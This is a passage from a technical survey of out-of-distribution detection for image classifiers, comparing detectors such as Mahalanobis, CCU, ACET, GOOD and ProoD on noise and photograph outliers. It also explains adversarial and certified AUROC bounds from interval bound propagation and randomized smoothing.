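$$\rho = \frac{24}{\sqrt{82 \times 80}} \approx 0.30$$

This is a weak positive correlation, and ten detectors are too few to estimate it precisely. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 0.8, and two unrelated rankings would give a correlation at least this far from zero about four times in ten. Leaving out the Mahalanobis detector raises the correlation to 0.57. Leaving out the two VGG detectors instead lowers it to −0.19, so the positive value depends on two methods that did badly everywhere, perhaps because of their classifiers. The same calculation for CIFAR-100 and low-frequency noise gives 0.70. A closer match is plausible because low-frequency noise is smooth, as photographs are, but ten detectors are too few to show that the two kinds of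 noise differ.

The confidence interval also assumes that the detectors are independent draws from a larger population, but they aren't. Plain confidence, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector all start from an ordinary classifier, and three others were trained on the same photographs. The tables show that a detector can score well on one test and badly on another, but not how often that happens among detectors in general.

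Even the order within one column may be partly due to chance. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes 1,000 simulated evaluations of each of several detectors. The researchers resampled these to see which detector would come first in a typical study of five simulations. ODIN was usually the most likely to come first, but temperature scaling and OpenMax each had a substantial chance.

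### Why a distance can catch noise and miss photographs

*No True State-of-the-Art?* uses two artificial datasets to show that confidence and distance can detect different outliers. In one, the outliers lie far from both the training points and the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier is most confident far from its boundary, so confidence has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point has 100%. In the other, the outliers lie near the boundary and close to some stray training points, so confidence has an AUROC of 100% and distance detects them poorly.

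Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, looked for the reason that the Mahalanobis detector struggles with similar photographs. Let $h$ be the features of an image, $\mu_k$ the average features of class $k$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the features within classes. The detector computes

$$\min_k\,(h-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k)$$

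This score is a sum of terms, one for each independent direction in feature space, each divided by the usual variance in that direction. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the outliers were further from the class averages in the 120 directions of greatest variance. In the remaining directions the two datasets were about equally far from the averages, so those directions added variation to the total without helping to separate the datasets.

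Directions that don't separate outliers from in-distribution images can lower the AUROC considerably. Suppose each direction contributes 1 on average for an in-distribution image, with the variance of a squared standard normal variable. Outliers average 1.2 in each of 120 useful directions and 1 in each of the other 520. The AUROC would be about 84% using only the useful directions and about 68% using all 640.

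Ren and colleagues fix this by subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together, which largely cancels the unhelpful directions. This raised the AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%. When an outlier is far away in many directions, the original sum is large and the unhelpful directions matter little. That probably explains the good results on uniform noise, though Ren and colleagues did not test it.

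Tuning probably also explains some of the gap. In their experiments, the ordinary Mahalanobis detector scored 88.5% on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution, less than a point below plain confidence. Meinke and Hein's version adjusts the image first, as ODIN does, and they found its CIFAR-10 results depended strongly on the size of the adjustment.

### Why uniform noise gives extreme results

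The close resemblance between uniform noise images could also explain these extreme scores, and the distances between the images describe that resemblance more precisely. At any one position in two such images, the squared difference between their values averages 1/6. Over 3,072 positions, the squared distance averages $3072/6 = 512$, so the images are about $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$ apart. The standard deviation of that distance is only 0.24, so nearly all pairs are almost the same distance apart.

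Equal distances do not guarantee equal scores, since 22.6 is a long way in a space where no two images can be more than 55.4 apart. The missing step is a limit on how much a score can vary. For a score $s$ computed from independent uniform values, the Poincaré inequality gives

$$\text{standard deviation of } s \;\le\; \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla s\rVert^2}$$

If the score typically changes by 1 per unit of distance in its steepest direction, its standard deviation over all noise images is at most 0.32. Thousands of small independent effects cancel out, so the scores of two random images 22.6 apart practically never differ by 22.6, though in principle they could. A trained network's score can be much steeper, and the limit is then too loose to be useful.

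If a network gives every noise image about the same score, the AUROC is the share of photographs that score higher. At an AUROC of 97%, the detector would reject all the noise at the usual threshold, and at 91% it would accept all of it. The results of the ensemble and of evidential deep learning would make sense if they gave all the noise images about the same score, and that score was higher than most photographs receive. The CIFAR-100 result cannot change this much as easily because it averages over a hundred different classes.

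Results from another study are consistent with this. *Igeood* (2022) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds. For one of the detectors, the share of Gaussian noise rejected at the usual threshold averaged 42.7%, with a standard deviation of 49 points. Five percentages can only vary that much if most of them are close to 0 or 100. The AUROC was far steadier, with a mean of 93.7% and a standard deviation of 4.3 points, as one would expect if each network gave all the noise nearly the same score, slightly above or below the threshold. A single training run is therefore weak evidence of how a method handles noise. Meinke and Hein report one figure per case, so another seed might have given the ensemble a very different result.

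Networks also tend to put noise images in a single class. Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, found that CIFAR-10 classifiers labelled nearly all random noise images "bird", even after retraining from new starting weights or with another architecture. A network trained only on cats and dogs labelled all of them "cat". The noise did activate features, and "bird" did not have the largest constant added to its logit. Both results contradict Dai's first guess, that noise activates no features and these constants therefore decide the class.

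*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) reports that two ImageNet classifiers labelled practically every photograph "bottle" once the added noise was strong enough. The most common label usually differed between networks and experiments. Images with the same label can still have a wide range of confidences, so a shared label is weaker evidence than a shared score.

The explanation therefore still needs a direct test. One test would be to plot a single network's scores for several thousand uniform noise images and check whether they form a much narrower peak than its scores for CIFAR-100. Another would be to give each noise image its own brightness and contrast, which should make the results less extreme if they are extreme because the images are similar to each other.

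### How CCU limits confidence around noise

CCU does not leave its behaviour on noise to extrapolation. It estimates the density of in-distribution images, $p_{\text{in}}$, and of training outliers, $p_{\text{out}}$, and uses them to adjust the probabilities $q_k$ of an ordinary network:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,q_k(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Perfect training with outliers would produce the same mixture, but CCU computes it explicitly from its two density estimates. The adjustment never changes the predicted class. CCU's CIFAR-10 test error was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for the ordinary network.

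Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. More powerful density models can assign high density to strange inputs, and nobody had a way to control them far from the data. Meinke and Hein control the Gaussians by making every outlier Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest in-distribution one, so $p_{\text{out}}$ falls off more slowly than $p_{\text{in}}$. Far enough from the training data, the outlier density dominates and the confidence approaches $1/K$, even if $q_k$ comes from a ReLU network whose own confidence approaches 100%.

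The same idea gives a bound for a whole ball of radius $R$ around an image $x_0$. By the triangle inequality, no point in the ball is more than $R$ closer to an in-distribution centre $\mu_j$ than $x_0$ is, or more than $R$ further from an outlier centre $\nu_l$. The ratio $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$ therefore cannot exceed

$$b(R) = \frac{\sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\big(-\max\{d(x_0,\mu_j)-R,\,0\}^2/2\sigma_j^2\big)}{\sum_l \beta_l \exp\!\big(-(d(x_0,\nu_l)+R)^2/2\theta_l^2\big)}$$

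where $d$ is the distance, $\sigma_j$ and $\theta_l$ are the widths of the Gaussians, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_l$ are their weights. Even if the network gives one class 100%, the confidence anywhere in the ball is at most

$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1+K\,b(R)}{1+b(R)}$$

In a one-dimensional example with ten classes, the in-distribution and outlier densities are Gaussians centred at 0, with widths 1 and 2 respectively. At distance 4 from 0, the density ratio is 0.005 and the confidence is at most 10.4%. For the ball of radius 1 around the point at distance 5, the formula gives an upper bound of 15.1%, although the confidence cannot exceed 10.4% anywhere in that ball. The bound is loose because it allows for a point moving towards the in-distribution centre and away from the outlier centre at once, which is impossible here because the centres coincide.

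Since $b(R)$ grows with $R$, a simple numerical search finds the largest ball for which $b(R)$ stays within a chosen limit. Meinke and Hein set the confidence limit at 11% for ten classes and 1.1% for a hundred. With ten classes, the 11% limit requires the in-distribution density to stay below about 1.1% of the outlier density throughout the ball.

### Attacks near uniform noise

Meinke and Hein computed these balls around 200 uniform noise images and searched each ball for the image that each detector scored as most in-distribution. The attack took 500 gradient steps from each of 50 random starting points. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, every attacked noise image scored above practically every photograph on six of the ten detectors, giving them an AUROC of 0.0%: plain confidence, evidential deep learning, the ensemble, ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and outlier exposure. Monte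 Carlo dropout scored 23.9%, the GAN method 25.3%, ACET 99.9% and CCU 100%.

The Mahalanobis detector fell from 100% to 0% on images that started as uniform noise. The GAN method still scored 100% for the SVHN classifiers but fell to 15.3% for CIFAR-100.

These balls allow large changes, and some attacked images ended up quite far from the original noise. CCU's distance divides a change in each direction by the standard deviation of the training images in that direction, so changes that are common among photographs, such as a shift in overall brightness, add little to the distance. The ball can be up to a thousand times longer in one direction than another. Meinke and Hein checked that none of the balls contained a training or test image. But the choice of region favours CCU, since they attacked every detector exactly where CCU has a guarantee.

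The guarantee is also too weak on CIFAR-10 to ensure that a threshold accepting 95% of photographs rejects the noise. CCU's confidence was below 11% on 5.29% of the test photographs, so that threshold would lie just below 11% and could let through attacked noise images that reached the full 11%. If all of them did, the AUROC would be 94.71%, the guaranteed value. The attack left the AUROC at 100%, which means that every attacked image had a lower confidence than the least confident photograph, whose confidence was 10.01%.

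Bitterwolf and colleagues later tested CCU against a different kind of change, in which every pixel value could move by up to 0.01. For CIFAR-10, the AUROC stayed at 100% near uniform noise, but it fell from 99.5% to 38.0% near low-frequency noise and from 93.0% to 23.3% near CIFAR-100 photographs.

The certificate gave no useful guarantee in any of these cases. The allowed changes form a small cube that extends equally along every pixel axis. A long, thin ball must be wide enough to contain the cube even in the ball's narrowest direction, which makes it enormous in the others. The resulting bounds on confidence were higher than any confidence on the test photographs, so the guaranteed AUROC was 0% even for uniform noise.

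Attack results depend on the strength of the attack as well as on the detector. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the Mahalanobis detector and tested it on meaningless images optimised to have a small Mahalanobis distance. The detector separated them from CIFAR-10 photographs better than plain confidence or ODIN did. It did much worse in Meinke and Hein's test, but they used a simplified version with only the last layer of features, because the code for the full version did not support gradient-based attacks.

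Other work confirms that a near-perfect AUROC is little guarantee of robustness. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), a single-step attack with tiny changes lowered a Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on house numbers from 99.4% to 34.5%, with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) covers more than 13 detectors, at least seven of which had been nearly perfect at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10. Its search through recognisable variations of outliers, rather than noise-like pixel changes, exposed failures the standard test had missed.

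### ACET with photographs or noise

ACET resisted the attacks near uniform noise even though it was trained on photographs. Meinke and Hein expected training on uniform noise to make it even more resistant there, so they trained a second version on uniform noise, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value. The table compares the AUROCs of the two versions.

| In-distribution and test outliers | ACET trained on photographs | ACET trained on uniform noise |
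|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 86.9% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 against house numbers | 93.7% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10 against low-frequency noise | 94.8% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 against uniform noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 against attacked uniform noise | 99.9% | 35.9% |
| CIFAR-100 against house numbers | 73.9% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 against low-frequency noise | 62.9% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100 against attacked uniform noise | 95.8% | 14.6% |

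Training ACET on uniform noise instead of photographs made it far weaker against attacks that start from uniform noise. Meinke and Hein attribute this to the shape of the allowed changes. The noise-trained version had learned to resist changes inside a cube, and CCU's long, thin balls overlap little with such cubes. On unaltered outliers, training on photographs worked better for the CIFAR-10 classifier but not for the CIFAR-100 classifier, which detected house numbers much better after training on noise.

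Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained ACET on photographs, which worked much better than the low-frequency noise of the original method. In training, they allowed changes of up to 0.01 to each value and replaced ACET's penalty with that of outlier exposure. Their CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 90.7% on CIFAR-100, against 84.3% for an ordinary network, so ACET can beat the baseline even though it did not in the ten-detector comparison. Under attack with changes of up to 0.01, the AUROC was 98.8% on low-frequency noise and 74.5% on CIFAR-100. With changes of up to 0.03, it was still 86.3% on uniform noise but only 34.5% on CIFAR-100.

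## Certified detectors on outliers they never saw

ACET's robustness was shown by experiment, whereas a certified detector comes with a proof that no change of a given size can raise an outlier's score above a stated value. Each proof covers one image, so it takes experiments to measure how strong the guarantees are on a new kind of outlier.

### Two bounds on the worst case

Suppose an attacker may move every pixel value of an outlier $z$ by up to $\epsilon$, as long as the result is still a valid image. The worst-case AUROC compares ordinary in-distribution images with the most damaging version of each outlier:

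$$P\Big(s(x) > \max_{\|z'-z\|_\infty \le \epsilon} s(z')\Big)$$

Finding this maximum exactly is infeasible for a network of realistic size, but two kinds of calculation bound it from below and above. An attack finds one changed image, whose score cannot exceed the maximum, so the AUROC computed from attacked scores, called the adversarial AUROC, is an upper bound on the worst-case AUROC. A certification method calculates a ceiling that the maximum cannot exceed, and these ceilings give the guaranteed AUROC, a lower bound. Suppose an attack raises an outlier's confidence from 30% to 45%, and a certificate puts the ceiling at 60%. A photograph with 70% confidence scores above this outlier under both measures, and one with 40% scores below it under both. A photograph with 50% confidence counts as a success only in the adversarial AUROC.

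The adversarial AUROC is only as reliable as the attack. Bitterwolf and colleagues took 500 gradient steps from each of five starting points, but the network's output was flat around many outliers, so the attack had no gradient to follow. For classifiers of handwritten digits, they also started from the images that had worked best in attacks on other networks. Without this step, CEDA would have looked much more robust than it was. The original evaluation of ATOM, the outlier-mining method, had a similar problem. It reported near-perfect detection under changes of up to 8/255 (about 0.031), but attacks by Meinke and colleagues cut the published CIFAR-10 network's AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 14.4% with changes of only 0.01.

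A detector without a useful certificate has a guaranteed AUROC of 0%. It may still be robust, but nobody has proved it.

### Interval bound propagation

The certified detectors here use interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in a network with a range. If an input value is 0.6 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the calculation starts from the interval between 0.5 and 0.7. Each layer then turns the intervals of its inputs into intervals for its outputs. A positive weight pairs the largest output with the largest input, and a negative weight pairs it with the smallest. With $W_+$ for the positive weights and $W_-$ for the negative ones, the bounds after a ReLU layer are

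$$\overline{h} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_+\,\overline{x} + W_-\,\underline{x} + b\big), \qquad \underline{h} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_+\,\underline{x} + W_-\,\overline{x} + b\big)$$

where a line above marks an upper bound and a line below marks a lower bound. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show both how this works and where it loses precision:

| Quantity | Value for the original input | Interval for $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
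|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.4 |
| output $h_1 - h_2$ | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 |

The output cannot reach 1.2, because that would require both $h_1 = 1.2$, which needs $x_1 = 0.7$, and $h_2 = 0$, which needs $x_1 = 0.5$. Within these intervals the output is $2x_2$, so its true range is 0.6 to 1.0. Interval bound propagation treats the two hidden units as if they varied independently. Its bounds are always valid, but they can be too wide.

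The excess width tends to build up from layer to layer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certifiably robust networks, describes the same difficulty with another kind of bound. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's output can change. Multiplying each layer's constant takes little compute but usually gives far too large a bound for the whole network. For this reason, certifying a network after ordinary training rarely works. In the experiments of Bitterwolf and colleagues, interval bounds on ordinary networks could not rule out 100% confidence around the outliers. The remedy is to compute the bounds during training and penalise them, so that the network learns weights that keep the intervals narrow.

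### GOOD: training on the bound

Bitterwolf and colleagues call their training method GOOD, for "guaranteed out-of-distribution detection". For each training outlier, it computes an upper bound $u_{kl}$ on the lead of logit $k$ over logit $l$ anywhere within the allowed changes. The confidence there can be at most

$$\max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \exp(-u_{kl})}$$

With ten classes, confidence is at most 23% if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, and at most 94% if the gap can reach 5. For the chimpanzee photograph on which the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was overconfident, one GOOD network's confidence provably stays at or below 22.7% under changes to the image of up to 0.01.

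Early in training, the bounds can be thousands of times larger than the classification loss. To keep them from overwhelming it, GOOD penalises the largest bound $u$ through $\log(u^2/2 + 1)$. This penalty is only about 13 for $u = 1000$, and it still falls as small bounds shrink, reaching 0.005 at $u = 0.1$. Training also raises $\epsilon$ and the weight of the penalty gradually. The final $\epsilon$ is 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.03 for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. All the GOOD networks below were trained on 50 million photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images.

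The images of dogs and trucks left in that collection conflict with the CIFAR-10 labels, because a network cannot assign high confidence to a labelled dog and also guarantee low confidence around a nearly identical training outlier.

To soften this, Bitterwolf and colleagues apply the worst-case penalty only to the easier outliers, a chosen share of each batch with the lowest worst-case loss. The rest get the same penalty computed on the unmodified images. GOOD60, for example, applies the worst-case penalty to the easiest 76 of the 128 outliers in a batch and the ordinary penalty to the other 52. GOOD100 applies the worst-case penalty to all of them and GOOD0 to none, which makes GOOD0 similar to outlier exposure. *RODEO* (2025) addresses the same conflict in adversarial training without certificates. It generates training outliers that are close to the in-distribution data but still conceptually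 distinguishable from it.

GOOD does not lower classification accuracy on CIFAR-10. GOOD100 labels 90.1% of the test images correctly, the same as an ordinary network of this architecture. When researchers instead used interval bounds to certify the labels of CIFAR-10 images under changes of 2/255, accuracy was only 71.2%.

### The hardest outliers depend on the in-distribution

The table gives the AUROCs of GOOD100 on the three test sets.

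| In-distribution and test outliers | Ordinary | Adversarial | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN against CIFAR-100 | 99.6% | 97.7% | 97.3% |
| SVHN against uniform noise | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| SVHN against low-frequency noise | 96.7% | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 against uniform noise | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 against low-frequency noise | 82.2% | 67.9% | 66.8% |

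Uniform noise is the easiest test set for both classifiers. For the house-number classifier, CIFAR-100 photographs are almost as easy, and low-frequency noise is by far the hardest. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is the hardest. The two halves of the table use different perturbation sizes, so the order within each half is more informative than comparing 73.5% with 66.8%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that the cause may be that house numbers, like low-frequency noise, are smooth. If the network tells house numbers from photographs by fine detail, that would explain all three SVHN results. Outlier exposure shows the same weakness on SVHN. Its ordinary AUROC was 100.0% on CIFAR-100 and 97.0% on low-frequency noise, but attacks lowered these to 60.2% and 8.0%.

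GOOD100 has a guaranteed AUROC of 54.2% on CIFAR-100, even when an attacker can raise the score of every outlier. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the same attack reduced the AUROC of outlier exposure from 92.4% to 11.0%. GOOD100 is therefore provably more robust, although its AUROC without an attack is 70.0%, far worse than the 84.3% of a network trained without outliers.

The contrast was more extreme for the handwritten-digit classifier. With changes of up to 0.3, its guaranteed AUROC was 100% on uniform noise but 3.3% on handwritten letters. Its ordinary AUROC on letters was 99.0%, even though it was not trained on them.

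### How much one noise score is worth

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained eight CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in the share of outliers given the worst-case penalty. As that share rises, detection of CIFAR-100 gets steadily worse, while detection of noise follows no clear pattern until the last increase.

| Network | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, guaranteed | Uniform noise, ordinary | Low-frequency noise, ordinary |
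|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD0 | 92.9% | 0.0% | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| GOOD20 | 90.3% | 11.8% | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| GOOD40 | 89.6% | 24.8% | 92.1% | 96.4% |
| GOOD60 | 88.6% | 34.9% | 91.8% | 97.5% |
| GOOD80 | 85.6% | 42.3% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| GOOD90 | 81.7% | 49.6% | 89.3% | 98.9% |
| GOOD95 | 80.3% | 50.8% | 96.6% | 92.0% |
| GOOD100 | 70.0% | 54.2% | 99.5% | 82.2% |

The AUROC on CIFAR-100 falls because the worst-case penalty also lowers confidence on real CIFAR-10 images, from an average of 81.0% for GOOD0 to 53.1% for GOOD95, so more of them score below the outliers. On uniform noise, the rank correlation between the share and the AUROC is only 0.14. From GOOD90 to GOOD95, the AUROC rises by 7.3 points on uniform noise but falls by 6.9 on low-frequency noise, so comparing only those two networks could lead to opposite conclusions depending on the noise used.

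The average confidence on uniform noise was 17.2% for GOOD90 and 12.6% for GOOD95. These networks give many photographs low confidence, so even a difference of a few points can determine whether the noise scores higher than a lot of them.

Repeated training runs would show how much of the variation is chance, but each GOOD network was trained only once. Meinke and colleagues repeated some of their own CIFAR-10 experiments five times. For a certified discriminator, which only separates in-distribution images from outliers, the standard deviation between runs was 3.6 points on low-frequency noise and 0.7 on CIFAR-100. Eight independent results with a standard deviation of 3.6 would span about 10 points on average, and the eight uniform noise scores in the table span 10.2. The comparison is rough because the detector and the type of noise differ, but it shows that chance alone could plausibly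 produce the spread on uniform noise, though not the 22.9-point fall on CIFAR-100.

If two methods each have one training run and the standard deviation across runs is 3.6 points, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $3.6\sqrt{2} \approx 5.1$ points. A gap of less than about 10 points is then weak evidence that one method is better. The corresponding figure for CIFAR-100 is about 2 points. Testing on more noise images would not reduce this variation, because it comes from training.

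Certification doesn't remove this variation either. On uniform noise, the guaranteed AUROC is 87.7% for GOOD90 and 95.8% for GOOD95, a difference of about eight points. Each guarantee is within two points of the network's actual worst case, and allowing changes three times as large lowers each guarantee by only 0.1 points.

### ProoD: a certified discriminator and an ordinary classifier

GOOD has to compute bounds through the whole classifier, which limits it to fairly shallow networks. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train it on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%. Their own method, ProoD ("provable out-of-distribution detector"), gives the two jobs to separate networks. A small discriminator with five layers estimates the probability $d(x)$ that an image is in-distribution, and an ordinary classifier of any architecture returns the class probabilities $q_k(x)$.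 ProoD combines them much as CCU does, with the discriminator in place of density estimates:

$$p_k(x) = d(x)\,q_k(x) + \frac{1-d(x)}{K}$$

Since $q_k$ cannot exceed 1, a bound on the discriminator is enough to bound the confidence:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\;\max_k\, p_k(x') \;\le\; \frac{K-1}{K}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} d(x') + \frac{1}{K}$$

If interval bound propagation shows that $d$ stays below 0.2 around an outlier, a ten-class detector's confidence stays below 28%, even if an attacker fully controls the classifier. This takes one bound per image, whereas GOOD has to account for every pair of classes, which means 10,000 ordered pairs for CIFAR-100.

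The discriminator trains first, using interval bounds only on the outliers. It then stays fixed while the classifier trains with outlier exposure on the combined prediction. With OpenImages photographs as training outliers, the CIFAR-10 version reached 95.0% accuracy, the same as an ordinary network.

ProoD also avoids the growing confidence far from the data that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. The last hidden layer of its discriminator has only non-negative values, and the final layer has only negative weights. Growing hidden values therefore push $d$ towards zero and the confidence towards $1/K$. The proof requires at least one hidden value to keep growing with distance from the data, which happened in every direction that Meinke and colleagues checked.

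The table gives AUROCs for the discriminator alone and for the joint model, with changes of up to 0.01.

| In-distribution and test outliers | Discriminator, ordinary | Discriminator, guaranteed | Joint, ordinary | Joint, adversarial | Joint, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 62.9% | 57.1% | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10 against uniform noise | 53.8% | 46.7% | 99.9% | 94.7% | 35.0% |
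| CIFAR-10 against low-frequency noise | 59.2% | 49.7% | 99.9% | 38.8% | 38.2% |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 56.1% | 52.1% | 76.6% | 17.4% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-100 against uniform noise | 40.9% | 37.0% | 99.7% | 87.0% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-100 against low-frequency noise | 29.6% | 26.4% | 98.9% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

In the last row, the joint model's ordinary score of 98.9% is misleading because it comes from the classifier, which has no certificate. Once an attack defeats the classifier, only the discriminator is left, and it gives low-frequency noise a higher score than a CIFAR-100 photograph about 70% of the time. The attack lowers the joint model's score to the guaranteed value of 9.0%, so the worst case is known almost exactly. This is still better than outlier exposure, which scored 0.5% under attack.

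The discriminator's noise score also depends heavily on the photographs it trained on. When Meinke and colleagues replaced OpenImages with Tiny Images, the discriminator's AUROC on low-frequency noise rose from 29.6% to 67.2%, while its AUROC on CIFAR-10 photographs fell only from 56.1% to 53.8%.

The joint guarantees are lower than the discriminator's own, partly because of an adjustment that improves ordinary detection. Before training the classifier, Meinke and colleagues add a constant to the discriminator's logit. For CIFAR-100 the constant is 5, which multiplies the odds of "in-distribution" by about 148. This raises a ceiling of 0.05 on an outlier's $d$ to 0.89, which allows a confidence of 89%. If the classifier's confidence on a photograph is 80%, the joint confidence can't be higher than 80%, even if $d$ is practically 1. The outlier can therefore get a higher confidence than the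 photograph, even though the discriminator ranked the two correctly.

For uniform noise, the worst case could lie anywhere between 12.1% and 87.0%. The bound may be loose or the attack may be too weak, and Meinke and colleagues consider a stronger attack a real possibility.

None of these guarantees helps much at a fixed threshold. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs, ProoD accepted 0.0% of unaltered low-frequency noise images and 100.0% of attacked ones. Meinke and colleagues conclude that no current method gives a useful guarantee on the joint model's false positive rate at this threshold (FPR95) in this setting.

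### Other certificates

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem of intervals widening from layer to layer. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image and averages the classifier's predictions. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, use the fact that this average can change only slowly. A change of Euclidean length $r$ can raise the confidence by at most

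$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{r}{\sigma} \approx 0.8\,\frac{r}{\sigma}$$

This works for any architecture, but the guarantee applies to the averaged classifier and holds only with high probability, because the average is estimated from a finite sample. The guarantee can also become useless when every pixel changes slightly. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 0.01 gives a change of length 0.55. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the formula then allows a rise of more than 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. To handle such changes, Franco and colleagues keep a certified discriminator like ProoD's in their full detector.

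Certification still lowers detection performance in more recent work. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) reports that certifying its detector lowers the mean AUROC from 90.8% to 85.1%, and keeps the uncertified version as the default. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) reports an AUROC of 86.0% to 86.2% for its CIFAR-10 detector at perturbation sizes from 0.001 to 0.004. Plain confidence also stays at about 82% over that range, so these sizes do little to distinguish robust detectors from fragile ones.

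Without a certificate, a detector's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, score 25 noisy copies of each image and combine the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary. Under attacks with changes of up to 8/255, their best version had an average AUROC of 58.8% over six outlier sets for CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8% for plain confidence. The attacks followed the gradient of the underlying score, so an attack on the complete method might lower the AUROC further. The six sets include CIFAR-100 but no synthetic noise.

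### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers one image and all changes to it up to a stated size. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the covered region is a cube with sides of 0.02, and filling the space of CIFAR-size images would take at least $50^{3072}$, or about $10^{5219}$, such cubes. Even certificates for 10,000 uniform noise images practically never cover the next one, because it would have to match one of them to within 0.01 in all 3,072 values. A prediction about the next noise image relies on ordinary sampling, with the results on earlier images serving as evidence because the new one comes from the same distribution.

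There is neither a certificate nor a sample for a new kind of image. Bitterwolf and colleagues found in experiments that guarantees still often carry over to test sets the network never trained on, but with exceptions. The guaranteed AUROC of the SVHN network GOOD80 was 87.7% on CIFAR-100, 91.3% on CIFAR-10, 96.7% on photographs of classrooms and 99.7% on uniform noise. It was only 3.9% on low-frequency noise, which could not have been predicted from the other four results.

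A certificate also covers only changes up to its stated size. Brightening an image by 0.05 exceeds a limit of 0.01, although a person would hardly notice. Guarantees for larger changes need a new calculation and are weaker. When the allowed change for the SVHN network GOOD100 doubled from 0.03 to 0.06, the guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 97.3% to 80.6%.

A proof may also cover only one of a detector's two kinds of error. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) certifies the false alarm rate on in-distribution data for a detector that keeps learning after deployment. In its stress test, an attacker moved the outliers' features towards those of in-distribution examples. The false alarm rate never rose, as the proof guarantees, but the share of outliers caught fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

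## Simple synthetic inputs as tests for ImageNet detectors

Most of the experiments so far used images of 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet classifiers take much larger photographs and sort them into 1,000 classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein tested detectors for these classifiers on synthetic outliers that any good detector should reject and on outlier photographs they had checked by hand. Several detectors that did well on the photographs accepted every plain black image.

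### Seventeen unit tests

In software engineering, a unit test checks that one small part of a program does something simple correctly. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein borrowed the name for 17 sets of synthetic images. Each set has 400 images, with sizes and file formats copied from random ImageNet photographs.

| Test | Recipe |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | independent values between 0 and 1 |
| Gaussian noise | values from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.5 |
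| Rademacher noise | every value either 0 or 1, with equal probability |
| Pixel permutation | an ImageNet photograph with its pixels shuffled |
| Smooth noise | blurred uniform noise, stretched to full contrast |
| Smooth noise+ | the same, with red, green and blue stretched separately |
| Smooth colour | blurred uniform noise with values close to one random colour |
| Smooth pixel permutation | a shuffled photograph, blurred but not stretched |
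| Blobs | blurred random values, with everything below 0.75 set to 0 |
| Black; white | every value 0; every value 1 |
| Shades of grey; monochrome | one random grey; one random colour |
| Tricolour; primary tricolour | three equal stripes of random colours; the same with each colour channel fully on or off |
| Horizontal stripes; vertical stripes | 4 to 20 stripes of random colours |

Smooth noise and smooth noise+ are low-frequency noise at full contrast. Smooth colour and smooth pixel permutation have similar soft patches at lower contrast.

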